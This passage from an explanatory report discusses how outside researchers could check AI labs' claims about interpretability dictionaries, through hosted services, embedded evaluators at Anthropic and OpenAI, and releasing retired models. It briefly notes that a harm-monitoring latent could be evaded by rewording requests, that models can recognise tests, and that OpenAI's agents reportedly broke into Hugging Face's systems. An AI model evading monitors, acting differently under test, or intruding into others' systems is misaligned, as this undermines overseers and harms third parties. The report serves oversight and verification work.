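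The discussion contains no identifiable reply from Anthropic. As a test, the critic proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the latent is at each occurrence. Someone with access to Claude and the dictionary could do this in an afternoon.

### What each kind of access would allow

Developers could let outsiders run some of these tests without publishing a model.

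| Question | Feature browser | Dictionary weights only | Hosted service | Working access to model and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label fit the displayed passages? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do latents recur in a larger dictionary? | By comparing labels | Yes | By comparing activity on the same text | Yes |
| Does the latent respond to a few stray words? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does raising the latent change behaviour? | No | No | Only if the service offers steering | Yes |
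| Does the dictionary beat a handicapped one? | No | No | No | Yes, with enough activations |

### A hosted service

A developer could run a service that takes a user's text and returns the activity of chosen latents. This would be enough for the Golden Gate test and most of what Ma and colleagues did. Neuronpedia and Goodfire have hosted tools for studying or steering open models, but no developer appears to offer such a service for a closed one. The closest precedent is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up, which Anthropic briefly let the public use in 2024. Users could see how steering changed Claude's answers, but they couldn't choose another latent or measure its activity.

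A service of this kind would not have to reveal any directions, but a careless design could reveal the model's width. The toy dictionary from the first section has five latents and a width of 3. Latent 4's score always equals −0.48 times latent 1's, minus 0.64 times latent 2's, plus 0.6 times latent 3's, and latent 5's score also follows from the first three. Anyone who collected all five scores on many texts would notice that only three vary independently and conclude that the width is 3. Customers once worked out the width of OpenAI's models from token probabilities in much the same way. The service could reveal far less by returning only values above the threshold, and less still by rounding those values into a few bands.

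Computing every latent could take a lot of processing. With 33.5 million latents and a hypothetical width of 8,192, the encoder needs about 275 billion multiplications per token, around four times as many as a dense 70-billion-parameter model needs to process that token. But one latent takes only 8,192 multiplications, so a service that let users choose a few latents at a time would need little more computation than running the model.

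The remaining risk is that someone might reword a harmful request until it no longer activated a latent associated with harm. This would help them only if the developer used that latent, or a similar one, to monitor requests. The developer could reduce the risk by withholding such latents, limiting the number of queries, and requiring users to identify themselves.

Users would also have to trust that the service was running the model and dictionary described in the paper. They could partly check this by submitting passages from the feature browser and comparing the results with the published activations.

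### Research under a confidentiality agreement

A developer could give a few researchers access to the model and dictionary under a contract that restricts what they publish. The researchers could steer the model, train deliberately weakened dictionaries, and report only the scores, which would reveal neither the original dictionary's directions nor its width. This largely addresses the concerns about secrecy and misuse, but the developer chooses the researchers and may control what they say.

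Labs have made similar arrangements for other purposes, as OpenAI did with Carlini and colleagues over the widths of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access under which outside evaluators now work at Anthropic. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.

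None of these arrangements is known to have involved testing a dictionary, though a narrow contract could cover such a test. Researchers could publish the test and its pass mark in advance, run it on latents they chose themselves, and report how many passed. Readers would still have to trust the researchers, but they would know that neither the researchers nor the lab had chosen the test after seeing the results.

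### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training and see how the company uses it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It says outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when a misaligned model may already have done damage inside the company. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that models can recognise tests. This last point is also a reason to examine a model's activations as well as its answers.

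In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic has gone further so far, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

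Anthropic can require METR to remove information from its publications if it falls into narrow categories defined in advance, but it can't veto a publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

It isn't clear whether METR can read Claude's activations or use Anthropic's dictionaries. Tools comparable to those of the risk teams might well include them, since Anthropic has used latents in its own assessments. But the ban on architectural details could prevent this, because a dictionary's weights reveal the model's width. Anthropic could solve this problem by letting METR use a tool that runs the dictionary without displaying its dimensions.

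OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse model internals to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitoring |
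| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

According to an OpenAI passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Saved versions contain the model's weights, so access to them could in principle allow any test in this section. However, the published terms for METR mention sampling from these versions, which means having them produce text and does not by itself require access to activations.

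Goodfire is the assessor explicitly assigned to study internals. But OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That could improve OpenAI's models, but it is a poor way to check OpenAI's claims.

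Goodfire also has commercial ties to the industry. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report relaying The Information, says that Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and that OpenAI discussed buying the company in 2026 for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers. Goodfire therefore has the right expertise, but also a reason not to embarrass its customers. Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, another of its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

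Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time.

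The time available differs too. Apollo has six people for four months, whereas the pilot in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. An earlier investigation was shorter still. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to cover in that time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed important details or was wrong, as Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

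Checking a dictionary is a much smaller job. The tests by Ma and colleagues took hours, and an assessor might finish them in a few days even on a far larger model if the company had the tools ready. Such tests could also help Apollo report what it learns from employees, which its terms bar it from publishing unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a latent for deception was unreliable, Apollo would need its own measurements to report this without OpenAI's confirmation.

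OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but an unfavourable finding is not reason enough. Readers may therefore learn that a claim about a model's internals failed a test and not see the data. An evaluator's report would be much better than the developer's word alone, but a sceptical reader could not repeat the test from it.

### Releasing retired models

If a lab published a retired model together with its dictionary, anyone could check the lab's claims about that model. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates, because both have well-known dictionaries and much stronger models have replaced them. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, and Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Sonnet that July. Neither company has published the weights, but Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve those of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists,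 and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep GPT-4's for future historians.

Some developers publish older models, as xAI did when it released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer versions had replaced it. But no developer appears to have released a formerly closed model together with a dictionary it had already trained for that model.

If outsiders had access to Claude 3 Sonnet and its three dictionaries, they could search for the 15 apparently missing safety latents, run the Golden Gate test, and compare Anthropic's dictionaries with handicapped ones. They could also fit a map between Gemma's activations and Claude's, which would independently measure for the first time how good a proxy Gemma is for a Claude model.

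The risks of misuse and of exposing design secrets are probably modest for a model from early 2024, though Anthropic might still object if its current models share parts of the design. Both companies might also worry that outsiders would find copyrighted or personal text in the weights, and they could never withdraw a model once people had downloaded it. A company with these concerns could keep the retired model on its own servers and let researchers study it there, including its activations.

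Outsiders can use a retired model to test Anthropic's earlier claims, but not to check whether Anthropic is right about Claude Mythos Preview. If nearly all the earlier claims passed, readers would have better grounds for trusting similar claims about current models. If many labels failed, the case for giving embedded evaluators access to the current dictionaries would be much stronger.
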